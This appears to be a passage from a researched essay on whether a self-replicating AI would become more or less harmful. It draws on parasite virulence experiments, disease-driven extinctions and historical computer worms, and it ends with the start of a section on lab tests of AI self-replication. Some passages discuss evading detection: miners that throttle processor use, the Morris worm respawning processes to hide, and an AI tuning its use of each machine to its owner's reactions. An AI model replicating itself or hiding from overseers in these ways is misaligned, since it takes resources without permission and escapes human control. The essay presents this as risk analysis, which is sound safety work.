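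Rafaluk and colleagues think that how the researchers handled the spores explains much of the difference. In the earlier experiment, they collected spores only from larvae found dead 35 to 50 days after egg laying and discarded any already released into the flour, so a parasite gained nothing by killing early. They also started every generation with 500 adult beetles, so the parasite never ran short of hosts. In the 2015 experiment, spores released early stayed in the tube and could infect the next generation. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that lasting spores caused the extinctions. But it suggests that the rules for passing on a replicator can determine whether it becomes more or less harmful.

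### When slower killing pays

A parasite that must kill its host to spread can benefit from killing it later. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* reports on 938 water fleas infected with the bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa*, which releases its spores when the flea dies. Fleas that died early contained few or no spores. The number of spores peaked in fleas that lived roughly 50 to 70 days, levelled off or dipped in those that lived somewhat longer, and reached a higher peak in the few that lived longest.

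These results suggest that the bacterium does best by killing the flea late, unless a predator eats the flea first and the spores are lost. The study compared infections with existing strains and did not let the bacterium evolve, so it indicates which strains should outcompete the others but does not show that they do.

This bacterium also sterilises its host, so even when it kills late, it does more harm than its effect on lifespan suggests. An infected flea can live for weeks and leave almost no offspring. Similarly, counting crashed servers would understate the harm done by an AI that kept servers running but left their owners no computing capacity.

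A longer stay in the host can also make a parasite more harmful. Silva and Koella (2025), in *Complex interactions in the life cycle of a simple parasite*, selected a mosquito parasite for early or late transmission over six host generations. The parasites selected for late transmission exploited their hosts more and killed more of them.

### When the parasite needs its host's offspring

Parasites evolve to be milder more predictably when they spread from parent to offspring, because they can't spread from a host that has no offspring. *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* (Pagán, Montes and colleagues, 2014) tested this with cucumber mosaic virus in thale cress, a small weed. The researchers passed three strains of the virus through five rounds of infection, with five separate lineages of each strain for each route. Some lineages spread only through seeds,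 others only by inoculation from plant to plant, and the rest alternated between the two. The researchers measured virulence as the share of seed weight that an infected plant lost compared with a healthy one.

| Virus strain | Original virus | Seeds only | Plant to plant only | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fny | 75% | 58% | 74% | 56% |
| LS | 76% | 60% | 78% | 62% |
| De72 | 68% | 60% | 70% | 61% |

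Virulence fell significantly in the Fny and LS strains when the virus spread through seeds, even when it alternated between spreading through seeds and from plant to plant. The change in De72 was not significant, and spread from plant to plant alone did not change virulence in any strain. Fny and LS also became better at infecting seeds, and the share of infected seeds rose from 2–3% to about 12%.

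The plants also changed. Descendants of the plants used for seed transmission tended to lose less seed to the virus that had evolved alongside them, but more to the original virus. Even the milder viruses reduced ordinary plants' seed production by more than half. Five rounds are too few to show the level at which virulence would stabilize.

An AI would be in a similar position if it multiplied only when the people running it did well and chose to make more copies. An AI that spreads by breaking into machines doesn't depend on people in this way.

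### Harm that evolves with no victim present

People would mostly be bystanders to a self-replicating AI, so the most relevant experiment may be one in which the victims played no part in the selection. In *Virulence and Pathogen Multiplication* (2011), Chapuis, Pagès and colleagues grew 80 lines of *Xenorhabdus nematophila*, a bacterium that kills insects, in broth without any insects. They moved a sample of each line to fresh broth every day for 40 days, or about 200 generations for half of the lines, and then injected about 2,000 cells from each line into wax moth larvae.

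The evolved bacteria killed insects faster than their ancestor did. The researchers had expected them to become weaker, since killing insects was no longer useful to them. In the study's statistical model, a larva injected with the evolved bacteria was about 60% to 70% more likely to die at any given moment than one injected with the ancestor. The researchers describe the increase as accidental.

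Faster growth only partly explains the increase in harm. The evolved lines started growing sooner than their ancestor, but among the lines diluted more heavily each day, those that started growing latest killed fastest. The bacterium was already a specialised killer before the experiment, and nearly all infected larvae died within 46 hours whichever bacteria they received. The experiment shows that existing harm can increase by accident, but not that a harmless replicator would become dangerous.

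As the theory predicts, such accidental changes can increase or decrease virulence. Cressler and colleagues describe one microbe that became less virulent after evolving defences against predators outside its host, and another that became more virulent after starving outside its host.

### How well theory and experiments agree

Cressler and colleagues concluded in their review that theory and experiments in this field "do not 'speak' to each other very well". The assumed trade-offs remain poorly tested partly because few experiments measure the death, transmission and recovery rates that appear in the theory's equations.

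Some of the predictions have more support than the assumptions behind them. The reviewers found strong evidence that transmission from parent to offspring lowers virulence, and considerable evidence that restricted movement does too. A deadly strain that cannot travel far soon uses up the hosts around it. This limit would do little to restrain an AI on the internet, which can often reach a distant machine as easily as a nearby one.

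Experiments have also supported the prediction that epidemics favour virulence. When researchers released two strains of a virus that infects bacteria, the more virulent strain dominated at first, but the milder one outcompeted it once most of the bacteria were infected, as a mathematical model had predicted.

Evidence is mixed on whether related parasites restrain one another. Close relatives should exploit a host more gently when they compete for it, because they would be taking resources from their own kin. But when parasites harm the host through shared molecules, close relatives cooperate better and do more damage. Copies of one AI model would be as closely related as possible, but we can't tell from this research whether they would restrain one another or do more damage together.

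The reviewers knew of no experiment that had directly varied how much a parasite spread through the environment. The beetle experiment, published the same year, did not vary this either, because spores could persist in all of its infected populations.

A lineage can become more virulent before the deaths of its hosts stop it. In *Experimental evolution of Plasmodium yoelii in single and helminth-coinfected mice* (2025), Dusuel, Bourbon and colleagues transferred a malaria parasite to new mice every 14 days. They kept five lines in otherwise healthy mice and five in mice that also had intestinal worms. Virulence rose in both groups because the fastest-multiplying parasites outcompeted the rest. A mouse that died before day 14 could not pass its parasites on, and deaths among the mice with worms ended that half of the experiment after seven transfers. The other half continued to ten.

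### Self-replicating programs that mostly stopped stealing

*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) studied the evolution of harmful behaviour in software. The experiment began with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code for a simple processor. In each round, every program received 24 units of energy and met a partner. Each instruction used one unit, and the program with more energy ran faster. A program could reproduce only by writing its own code over its partner's. The researchers supplied no code for copying, but programs that copied themselves emerged.

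The programs could also use an instruction that took energy from the partner. The program using it gained 80% of the energy its partner lost, and the rest disappeared.

Stealing stayed uncommon even when the programs met at random and could not remember earlier encounters, but it did not disappear. In one set of runs, where the researchers had made stealing easier to evolve, thieves averaged between 8% and 31% of the population, depending on how much energy they took at a time.

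This restraint appeared while energy was free. In a further experiment, programs received free energy only when their reserves were low and had to earn the rest by solving sums. If both partners solved a sum that needed only one program's input, each earned 120 units. If both solved a joint sum, which combined their inputs, each earned 144. A program that worked alone while its partner solved the joint sum earned 168 and left the partner with 48. The programs nevertheless came to favour the joint sum, and stealing declined again after a brief rise. They solved fewer sums when they received more free energy.

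Restraint was an advantage because theft destroyed energy that the thief needed too. A program that stole too much could drain the pair's energy before it had finished copying itself. Programs that didn't steal built up reserves, ran faster in later rounds, and could overwrite a thief while it was still running.

Waste alone did not produce restraint. In a simplified model, programs that stole energy took over if reproduction depended on the energy each program held after an encounter, but lost if it depended on the energy held before. In another version of the main experiment, the program with more energy always ran first, and programs with large reserves received no free energy. Under some settings, stealing then spread through much of the population.

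The programs that didn't steal also did harm, since they reproduced by erasing their partners. Jha and colleagues count them as cooperative only because they left the energy supply intact.

An AI running on stolen compute would mostly not meet the condition that favored restraint. The machine's owner would bear the loss, and the machine would usually have just as much computing power the next day. The AI would damage its own supply only if it crashed the machine or provoked the owner into shutting it down. Copies competing for the same server would be closer to the simulation, because each could exhaust the capacity they all needed. An AI that rented its compute with money from customers would also be closer, because harming them would cut its income. Stolen compute is more like the free energy that reduced the programs' benefit from solving sums.

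No one in these experiments traces damage to a particular replicator and removes it, as a system administrator might. The beetle experiment may therefore exaggerate how harmful AI copies would become if people were trying to delete them.

The replicators also cannot plan, so the experiments give no evidence on whether an AI that foresaw a shortage of machines would use them more sparingly.

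## Field records of invasive pathogens that wiped out their hosts

Most epidemics among wild animals end before the last host dies, even when the disease is very lethal, because too few healthy animals remain to keep it spreading. Suppose an infected animal passes a disease to each healthy animal around it at a rate of 0.001 a day. Infections last five days on average before the animal dies or recovers, so they end at a rate of 0.2 a day. Among 1,000 healthy animals, one infection causes one new infection a day, or five in total. Among 200 it causes one, and among 100 it causes half of one on average. The threshold is therefore 200 healthy animals, the rate at which infections end divided by the rate of transmission to each healthy animal (0.2/0.001). Below 200 the pathogen dies out, and the remaining animals can breed.

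A pathogen that kills its hosts faster needs more of them to keep spreading. If infections end at 0.4 a day and transmission stays the same, it needs 400 hosts. Carlson, Brookson and colleagues (2025), in *Pathogens and planetary change*, conclude that deadly animal epidemics often limit themselves in this way and are unlikely to wipe out a whole species on their own. The saiga, a Central Asian antelope, survived two mass die-offs. In 2015, during unusually warm and humid weather, a normally harmless bacterium killed 60% of the world's saiga, and two years later a livestock virus killed 80% of a population in Mongolia.

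Few animals may survive despite this threshold, because many are already infected when the number of healthy animals falls to 200, and they go on spreading the disease. In the standard mathematical model of an epidemic, with the original rates and a disease that kills every animal it infects, an outbreak among 400 animals leaves about 81 alive. An outbreak among 1,000 leaves about seven, because many more animals are infected by the time it starts to slow. A population of seven could then die out because of a hard winter or a shortage of mates.

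### What removes the threshold

In 2005 the ecologists de Castro and Bolker reviewed how disease can cause extinction despite the threshold. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (2024) builds on their account. A pathogen can persist in a reservoir, either a tolerant host species or an environment such as water or soil. It can spread through contacts that stay frequent when hosts become rare. Or the host population can be so small that chance events wipe it out.

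Mating is the usual example of contact that stays frequent, since animals search for mates even when few are left. Suppose each infected animal passes a sexually transmitted disease to one other a day, whatever the population size.

| Healthy hosts left | New infections per infection, if contacts thin out with the population | New infections per infection, if contacts stay constant |
|---|---|---|
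| 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 200 | 1 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 5 |

A disease can also spread in both ways. If mating adds 0.1 infections a day to the original rate, each infection causes 0.5 more in total, and the threshold falls from 200 hosts to 100. If mating adds more than 0.2 a day, there is no threshold. *Host parasite population dynamics* likewise shows, in a general model, that even a small amount of transmission that doesn't depend on density makes it possible for a parasite to drive its host extinct.

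Tasmanian devils, which are carnivorous marsupials, spread a facial cancer when they bite one another and transfer living tumour cells. Most of the biting happens around mating. At one site the number of devils fell by up to 90% in 12 years, yet more than half of the two- and three-year-olds still had the disease. This is hard to explain if transmission falls with population density.

Tasmanian devils have not died out, though, and their populations have evolved quickly in genes related to resistance. When McCallum and Jones assessed the threat to the devils in *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* (2006), they knew of no pathogen confined to a single host species that had driven that species extinct. In the extinctions they knew of, the pathogen usually had another host that it hardly harmed.

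Such a reservoir keeps infecting the vulnerable species from outside. Suppose tolerant animals infect 1% of the healthy frogs in a pond each day, so that each frog's daily risk stays the same as the population shrinks. If every infection is fatal and no frogs are born, 1,000 frogs fall to about 26 in a year and to fewer than one in two years.

A pathogen can wipe out a very small population without such a continuing source of infection. The last known individuals of the Polynesian tree snail *Partula turgida* lived in a colony at London Zoo, where a single-celled parasite killed them. *One Health, emerging infectious diseases and wildlife* (2017) describes this as the first time disease was definitively identified as the cause of a species' extinction. But the parasite only completed the extinction, because other causes had already eliminated the snail from the wild.

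### Chytrid fungus, avian malaria and chestnut blight

During the past century, traders in live amphibians spread the chytrid fungus from the Korean peninsula around the world. The fungus infects many species, some of which carry it without falling ill.

Reeder, Pessier and Vredenburg (2012), in *A Reservoir Species for the Emerging Amphibian Pathogen Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis Thrives*, tracked two frog species in a basin of mountain lakes in California. The mountain yellow-legged frog lived in 31 of the basin's water bodies in 2003 but in only nine by 2010, after the fungus had spread through the basin from north to south. The Pacific chorus frog was still present in all 26 of its original water bodies and had colonised another, although eight of the 12 chorus frogs the researchers swabbed carried the fungus.

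In the laboratory, several chorus frogs lived for months with more than 10,000 spores on their skin, roughly the number that kills a yellow-legged frog. Only one became seriously ill. On the healthy carriers, the fungus grew in patches with normal skin between the patches, which may be how the frogs survived. Infected frogs released an average of 68 spores a minute into water. That figure may be too high, because spores could have built up on the skin beforehand, and the test detected the fungus's DNA whether or not the spores were alive. Even so, the chorus frogs could probably keep supplying the lakes with spores while the yellow-legged frogs died out.

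Comparing places with and without reservoirs gives better evidence that they matter. Mangan, McCallum and colleagues (2025), in *Differential recruitment drives pathogen‐mediated competition between species in an amphibian chytridiomycosis system*, cite surveys of Australia's endangered corroboree frog, in which 41.4% of the frogs had the fungus where a tolerant species shared their habitat, compared with 2.6% where that species was absent. The sites might differ in other ways too, so an intervention in Arizona is more convincing. The fungus disappeared from amphibian communities there after conservationists removed invasive American bullfrogs, which tolerate it.

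A species that breeds fast enough can keep the fungus going even when infection kills many of its members. Mangan and colleagues modelled two Australian stream frogs. Lesueur's frog dies of the infection at more than twice the annual rate of the spotted tree frog, yet only the spotted tree frog is in danger of extinction. Lesueur's frog matures about a year earlier and lays at least twice as many eggs. Introduced trout also eat the spotted tree frog's tadpoles but leave those of Lesueur's frog alone. Lesueur's frog therefore stays numerous and sheds many spores into the water the two species share. When the researchers simulated removing the trout and releasing captive-bred tadpoles, the spotted tree frog recovered even though the amount of fungus in the water rose. Whether a victim survives a steady source of harm thus depends partly on how fast it can replace its losses.

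The fungus also survives for a while without any amphibian. *Survival of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Water* (2003) reports that swimming spores were still present in lake water after up to seven weeks. Activity was intermittent during that time, and no one has found a dormant spore that could last for years, according to *Double-edged effects of aquatic environmental biofilms on Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis growth and inhibition* (2025). The fungus might therefore survive only a short gap between hosts in water alone. But *Parallels in Amphibian and Bat Declines from Pathogenic Fungi* (2013) notes that in mathematical models, amphibians are more likely to die out the longer spores last in the environment.

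Mosquitoes spread avian malaria to Hawaii's native birds. The mosquito that carries the parasite arrived on the islands as early as 1826. At least 12 species of native land bird disappeared around 1900, about when researchers first detected the parasite there. *One Health, emerging infectious diseases and wildlife* attributes the loss of about a third of the honeycreepers, a group of small forest birds, to infectious disease. Introduced birds tolerate malaria much better, so mosquitoes can pick up the parasite from them and pass it to the last members of a vulnerable species. The number of infected mosquitoes hardly depends on the number of native birds.

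No one can test whether the extinct birds were susceptible to malaria, and the same mosquito also spreads a bird virus called avian pox. The case for malaria depends largely on where the surviving species live. Several remain only high on the mountains, where it is too cold for malaria to spread (below about 13°C). A rise of 2°C would move that limit above the highest rainforest on the island of Hawaii, leaving the birds no refuge.

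Chestnut blight, a fungus from Asia, began killing American chestnuts around New York in the early 1900s. It enters through wounds and grows in the bark until it has encircled the trunk, which kills everything above that point. It killed billions of trees in about half a century. The fungus does not immediately lose its habitat when it kills a tree, because it can keep producing spores on the dead wood. It also lives on Asian chestnuts, which tolerate it, and on several oaks, which it damages less.

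The American chestnut still exists because the blight fungus rarely kills the roots. Old stumps send up shoots, which usually become infected and die back before they are large enough to produce many nuts. Ecologists call the species functionally extinct because it no longer forms the forest canopy or feeds the animals that ate its nuts. A count of extinct species would not include this loss.

### Myxoma and the rabbits that survived it

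In Australia, the myxoma virus depended on rabbits to spread, although mosquitoes and fleas carried it between them, so killing rabbits limited its own spread. The strain released in 1950 killed almost every rabbit it infected. Less lethal strains soon replaced it, since rabbits that lived longer gave insects more time to pick up the virus. According to Wargo and colleagues, myxoma provided the first empirical evidence for the virulence trade-off. Anderson and May's explanation, based on slow recovery, was later replaced by a trade-off between how fast the virus spreads and how long it keeps spreading, which fitted the field data better.

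*The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* (Visher, Evensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the virus's virulence began to rise again once rabbits evolved resistance. This contradicts the claim that diseases become mild, for which people often cite the early years of this history as proof.

The square-root example used earlier for the trade-off shows how resistance can have this effect. In that example, the most successful strain caused a death rate of 0.1 a day and killed half the hosts it infected. Suppose that rabbits evolve resistance that halves the death rate each strain causes, and that transmission depends on this reduced rate. The most successful strain would then cause a death rate of 0.2 a day in rabbits without resistance and kill two-thirds of them. Infected wild rabbits would die as often as they did before resistance evolved, while a rabbit from an unexposed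 population would face a deadlier virus.

A bacterial disease of North American house finches followed a similar course. Mild strains spread fastest at first, because sick birds travel less, and more virulent strains then replaced them. After the finches began to evolve resistance, the bacterium kept becoming more virulent, causing worse symptoms without multiplying faster.

Natural selection favoured a mutation that makes West Nile virus very deadly to American crows, but Visher and colleagues caution that the mutation's advantage may have arisen in another bird species or in mosquitoes. If so, the virulence in crows was coincidental, a by-product of selection elsewhere, and evolution in the crows would not have restrained it.

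### How many extinctions disease has caused

Smith, Sax and Lafferty found in 2006 that disease had contributed to only 31 of 833 recorded extinctions of plants and animals, or just under 4%. A later count by Saban and Wiens covers 912 species lost over the past 500 years. Invasive species on islands caused most of the losses on which earlier forecasts of mass extinction were based, according to the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (2025). Those losses can include deaths from disease, because researchers often count introduced pathogens as invasive species.

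Disease is also easy to miss as a cause of extinction. Two native rat species on Christmas Island vanished within about a decade of the arrival of black rats in 1899. People at the time reported many sick native rats. Much later, researchers tested museum specimens of the native rats for a blood parasite common in black rats. They found genetic traces of it in specimens collected after 1899, but not in earlier ones. Few extinct species have left specimens from both before and after a pathogen's arrival. MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, argue that biologists may have underestimated the role of disease in past extinctions.

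The figures for amphibians could be too high for the opposite reason. The 90 presumed extinctions attributed to chytrid fungus are nearly three times the 31 in the 2006 count for all diseases. But Heard, Smith and Ripp (2011), in *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, found confirmed cases of illness from the fungus in only 14% of the species listed as at risk from it on the main international list of threatened species. The fungus may still have caused declines where it was not confirmed, since many of these frogs live in remote places and some had disappeared before anyone knew what to look for. But much of the attribution relies on the timing and pattern of declines.

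Even an accurate percentage would not measure the chance that a newly arrived pathogen wipes out a species, because most arrivals that did little went unrecorded. The 4% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a self-replicating AI would be to cause a catastrophe. The individual cases are more useful because they show which conditions made extinction possible.

### Pathogens that did not need their victims

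Chytrid fungus, avian malaria and chestnut blight could all persist while a vulnerable species disappeared. Myxoma in Australia and the devils' cancer depended on the animals they killed, and those animals still exist. A few well-studied diseases cannot establish a rule, and the devils might yet die out. But the pattern is what we would expect from the threshold, and Carlson and colleagues link several prominent extinctions of wild animals to fungi that can survive in the environment.

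An AI running on machines would meet this condition more fully than any of these pathogens. As long as the machines kept working, the AI could keep copying itself even if the human population fell, just as the fungus persisted in lakes full of chorus frogs after the yellow-legged frogs were gone.

A replicator that can survive without its victim is not necessarily dangerous, and many pathogens with reservoirs threaten no species. The chytrid fungus was dangerous to the yellow-legged frog because it also fed on the frog's skin and multiplied on each frog it reached. Malaria parasites likewise multiplied in the blood of the birds that died out. These pathogens did not depend on their victims for survival, but exploiting them guaranteed continued contact. An AI does not feed on people, so copying itself would not bring it into contact with each remaining person in the same way.

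Diseases have sometimes harmed species they never infected. Carlson and colleagues describe evidence that the loss of amphibians that eat mosquito larvae to a fungal disease may have increased human malaria in Costa Rica and Panama. The collapse of bat populations from white-nose syndrome, another fungal disease, may have led farmers in the eastern United States to use more insecticide, which may have raised infant mortality. Both causal chains have several steps, and the evidence for them is less direct than the evidence that a fungus killed a frog.

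The eelgrass limpet, a small sea snail, lived on eelgrass along the Atlantic coast of North America. It died out after a disease caused by a slime mould destroyed most of the eelgrass there in the 1930s. Some eelgrass survived in brackish water, but that water was not salty enough for the limpet. The slime mould did not feed on limpets, and their extinction did not affect its spread. *Infection induced Host Extinction* lists such indirect losses separately from those in which a pathogen kills its own host.

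The limpet is a closer parallel to people harmed by AI than the frogs, because the pathogen harmed it only by destroying the eelgrass they both depended on. The limpet was also unusually vulnerable. Eelgrass was its only source of food and shelter, and it could neither move to the surviving plants nor do anything about the disease. People have more alternatives and can remove the cause, so an AI would have to take something equally hard to replace, over a very wide area, to threaten everyone in the same way.

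## The record of computer worms that did damage by spreading

Computer worms are the closest historical test of the comparison between pathogens and self-replicating AI, because they already run on computers and harm people they do not need as hosts. Damage to the computer a worm runs on, such as a slowdown, a crash or a wiped disk, is virulence in the strict sense of harm to the host. The patients, travellers and customers who rely on that computer are bystanders.

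### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program began copying itself across the internet, which then connected just over 60,000 computers. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how it broke in by exploiting flaws in common software and guessing passwords. Spafford and others who studied the code found no instructions to damage anything. The New York Times soon identified the author as Robert T. Morris, a student at Cornell University, but Spafford considered his motive unknown.

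The damage came from how the program handled reinfection. A new copy normally checked whether another was already running on the same machine, and if so, one of the two would quit, but only after a long time spent guessing passwords. The check could also fail on a busy machine. One copy in seven skipped the check and kept running indefinitely, which Spafford thinks was probably the main reason machines became overloaded. The University of Pennsylvania's machines, which were immune, logged 210 attempted infections in 12 hours. If 210 copies had got into one vulnerable machine, about 30 would have kept running indefinitely.

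Administrators measure a computer's load by the number of programs waiting for the processor. On a machine linking a site to the network, the load was usually below 10 at night. At the University of Utah it reached 100, and Princeton's main computer crashed at 68. Many sites disconnected themselves, and the US Defense Communications Agency cut the links between the military and research networks for almost 24 hours. The research institute SRI shut down more than 120 machines, at least half of which turned out to be uninfected.

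The harm led people to remove the worm, but it also slowed the removal. Spafford's machines were too overloaded for him to read an email containing a partial fix. Overloaded machines and networks delayed another warning, with instructions for stopping the worm, by well over 24 hours. Sites that had disconnected from the network could not receive instructions over it. Most machines were back online by 8 November.

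No complete count of the infected machines exists. Spafford puts the share at under 5%, which would be at most about 3,000 machines, while other accounts give 10%, or about 6,000.

### Slammer and Welchia

Slammer, released on 25 January 2003, was 376 bytes of code that fitted into a single network packet. An infected machine sent that packet to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

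Slammer had no instructions to cause damage, but its packets filled the network connections that infected machines shared with others. Some of Bank of America's cash machines failed, airlines cancelled flights, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, could not use their data-entry terminals. In South Korea, internet services went down nationwide for hours, according to Datamation's *Internet Recovering from Slammer Attack*.

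The copies also slowed one another down by competing for bandwidth. Early in the outbreak, an infected machine sent about 4,000 packets a second on average. After three minutes the worldwide total levelled off at about 55 million a second, or roughly 730 for each of 75,000 machines. This crowding came too late to protect many machines, because the worm was already sending enough packets to try each of the internet's 4.3 billion or so possible addresses once every 78 seconds.

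Many sites began blocking Slammer's packets within an hour, which eased the congestion but prevented hardly any infections. They could do this safely because few essential services used the same channel. Moore and colleagues note that if Slammer had spread through the channel that carries web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm.

Even a worm written to repair computers can cause outages. In August 2003 the Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Another worm, Welchia, used the same flaw to enter machines, remove Blaster and install Microsoft's patch. It was programmed to delete itself the following January, according to the technology site SmarterMSP. But Welchia sent so many test messages in search of machines that it overwhelmed networks.

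Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that Welchia almost stopped web services on 50,000 US Navy and Marine Corps computers while the Navy was preparing to install the patch itself. The Blaster worm had never infected that network. In Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003), a Navy captain called the result an "unintentional denial-of-service attack", meaning a flood of traffic that keeps legitimate users out.

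Later that year Welchia got into the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants. A spokesperson quoted in InternetNews' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* said the worm had slowed the network but not damaged the system. The department cut communications between its domestic and overseas offices while it cleaned the machines. It could not issue visas anywhere in the world during the shutdown, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003), so the response to the worm caused some of the harm to applicants.

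Welchia's good purpose did not reduce its traffic. An AI whose copies all meant to help people could cause outages in the same way.

### Witty, which destroyed its hosts

The Witty worm of March 2004 is a good test of whether a worm stops its own spread by disabling its hosts. It infected computers running certain security software. Each infected computer sent 20,000 copies of the worm to random addresses, tried to overwrite a small random section of a disk, and repeated the cycle until it crashed.

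Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimate that the Witty worm infected about 12,000 machines, most of them within 45 minutes. After 12 hours, half had stopped sending copies. Shannon and Moore think this was mainly because the worm had crashed them, although people were also cleaning machines and blocking traffic. By then the worm had already reached nearly every machine it was going to infect, so killing its hosts shortened the outbreak without making it much smaller. Weaver and Ellis (2004), in *Analyzing the Attacker*, also judged that the worm's gradual damage to disks did not significantly slow its spread.

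Machines infected with the Witty worm sent an average of 357 copies a second, and about 12,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) explain in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* that the worm chose which disk to overwrite using a random number with eight possible values. On a machine with one disk, only about one attempt in eight would have succeeded.

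| How long the machine keeps sending | Copies sent | New infections early in the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Until the first attempt to overwrite a disk (56 seconds) | 20,000 | 0.06 |
| Until the first successful attempt, on average (7.5 minutes) | 160,000 | 0.45 |
| 1 hour | 1.3 million | 3.6 |
| 12 hours | 15 million | 43 |

Witty would have died out if the first successful overwrite had always crashed the machine, because each infection would then have caused fewer than one more. But many machines kept running for hours. A version that crashed machines after 72 minutes instead of 12 hours would still have caused about four new infections per machine. The virulence trade-off applied to Witty, but the worm crashed machines far too slowly for it to matter.

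The security company F-Secure thought the count of 12,000 machines infected by Witty was probably too low, because the worm corrupted many machines before they had sent enough packets for outside observers to notice them.

Researchers disagree about whether Witty's author chose the first victims. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the worm initially targeted a US military base. Errata Security (2014) argues that the military's security software monitored so many addresses that one of the first random packets would have infected it by chance. Either way, the worm then spread to random addresses.

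### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two worms in 2017 carried code designed to disable computers. The attackers intended this damage, but much of the harm reached people they had not singled out.

WannaCry, a worm that locked computers and demanded a ransom, affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, starting on 12 May 2017. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS), although the NHS was not its specific target. Of those 80 trusts, 34 reported infections that locked them out of devices. The other 46 were disrupted for other reasons, such as shutting down their email as a precaution. The National Audit Office gives an estimate of more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. Five emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere.

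*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day during the week of the attack. It valued the lost activity at £5.9 million. The government estimated the cost to the NHS at about £92 million, including the cost of restoring systems. The study found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, but Ghafur and colleagues call deaths a crude measure of harm. At least 139 people with possible cancer had urgent appointments cancelled.

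*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* links disruption from WannaCry to a higher hospital mortality index for 2017. A week of disruption seems unlikely to explain a difference over a whole year, so the affected hospitals may have differed in other ways.

NotPetya struck on 27 June. US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The attackers had aimed it at Ukrainian organisations, including banks, newspapers and electricity companies, according to Lawfare, but the program could spread to any connected network. It reached Heritage Valley Health System's two hospitals and 78 other medical facilities in Pennsylvania. Heritage Valley lost access to critical systems, including those for surgery and radiology, for about a week, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns*. The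 US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the combined losses of Heritage Valley, a delivery company and a drug manufacturer at nearly $1 billion. Estimates of the worldwide damage run to $10 billion or more.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that disruption spread from the firms NotPetya hit to their customers, amplifying the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

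### Restraint in programs that steal computing power

Hidden cryptocurrency miners are programs that use other people's computers to earn digital money. A miner that uses the whole processor earns the most per day, but it makes the computer slow and hot, so the owner is more likely to find it. Some miners therefore use only part of the processor, or pause when the owner is working or opens a program that displays processor use.

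In an invented example, owners remove a cryptocurrency miner at a rate of 0.01 + 0.09*u*² a day, where *u* is the share of the processor it uses. A miner that uses the whole processor lasts ten days on average and does ten days' worth of full-speed computing. One that uses a third lasts 50 days and does almost 17 days' worth, the most possible at any share. One that uses a tenth lasts about 92 days but does only about nine days' worth. This is a virulence trade-off within each infected machine, in which detection ends the infection before the host dies.

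A worm can hide without limiting how much of a machine it uses. Copies of the Morris worm regularly replaced themselves with new processes, which helped conceal the worm because no single process appeared to have used much processor time. This also helped the worm take more of the machine, because the operating system gave long-running programs lower priority and a new process regained normal priority.

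Rohlf (2024) argues in *AI Replication* that large worms became less common partly because attackers prefer stealth, patching became faster and software became more varied. Moore and colleagues warned in 2003 that a worm like Slammer could stop searching for targets once it had infected every vulnerable machine. If Slammer had stopped after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. The best-known worms are therefore likely to be easier to notice than worms in general.

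People who write cryptocurrency miners decide in advance how much of a machine's computing capacity the program will use. An AI that could observe how each machine's owner reacted might adjust how much it used on that machine.

### How people stopped the worms

Staff at Purdue University found that they could block the Morris worm by creating a directory named "sh" in the folder where it put its temporary files. The worm could not adapt to this. WannaCry stopped locking computers on the evening of its first day because a researcher activated a kill switch in the program. A programming error kept Witty from reaching about 10% of vulnerable machines, according to Kumar and colleagues, and the worm's copies could not correct the error.

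Each worm also depended on specific software flaws. The Morris worm could run on only two families of computer, which protected most of the internet. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, observe that patching a worm's fixed set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt its spread, but would not be enough against the AI-driven worm they built. Patches help only if people install them. WannaCry and NotPetya both exploited a flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for months earlier.

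The Morris worm, Slammer and Welchia are strong evidence that copying alone can disrupt services on a large scale, without anyone choosing the victims. But none of the worms described here threatened human survival. The outages lasted from hours to weeks, and people could usually find substitutes. During WannaCry, NHS staff used pen and paper, shared information on their own phones, and sent patients to other hospitals. Disconnecting infected machines works as a defence only while people can manage without them. A replicator that kept returning after clean-up, or that occupied machines with no substitute, would make this defence much harder to use.

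## Laboratory tests of AI self-replication

Earlier worms relied on a fixed set of software flaws. A language model that can run commands on a computer might find other flaws. Since 2025, several groups have tested how well such models can copy themselves from one machine to another.

The AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests give a baseline for 2025. They covered 65 tasks that replication might involve, sorted into 20 groups, but did not test the whole process at once. On 15 of the groups, the best of seven leading models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The models were good at renting computing power and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use and struggled to set up copies that kept running.

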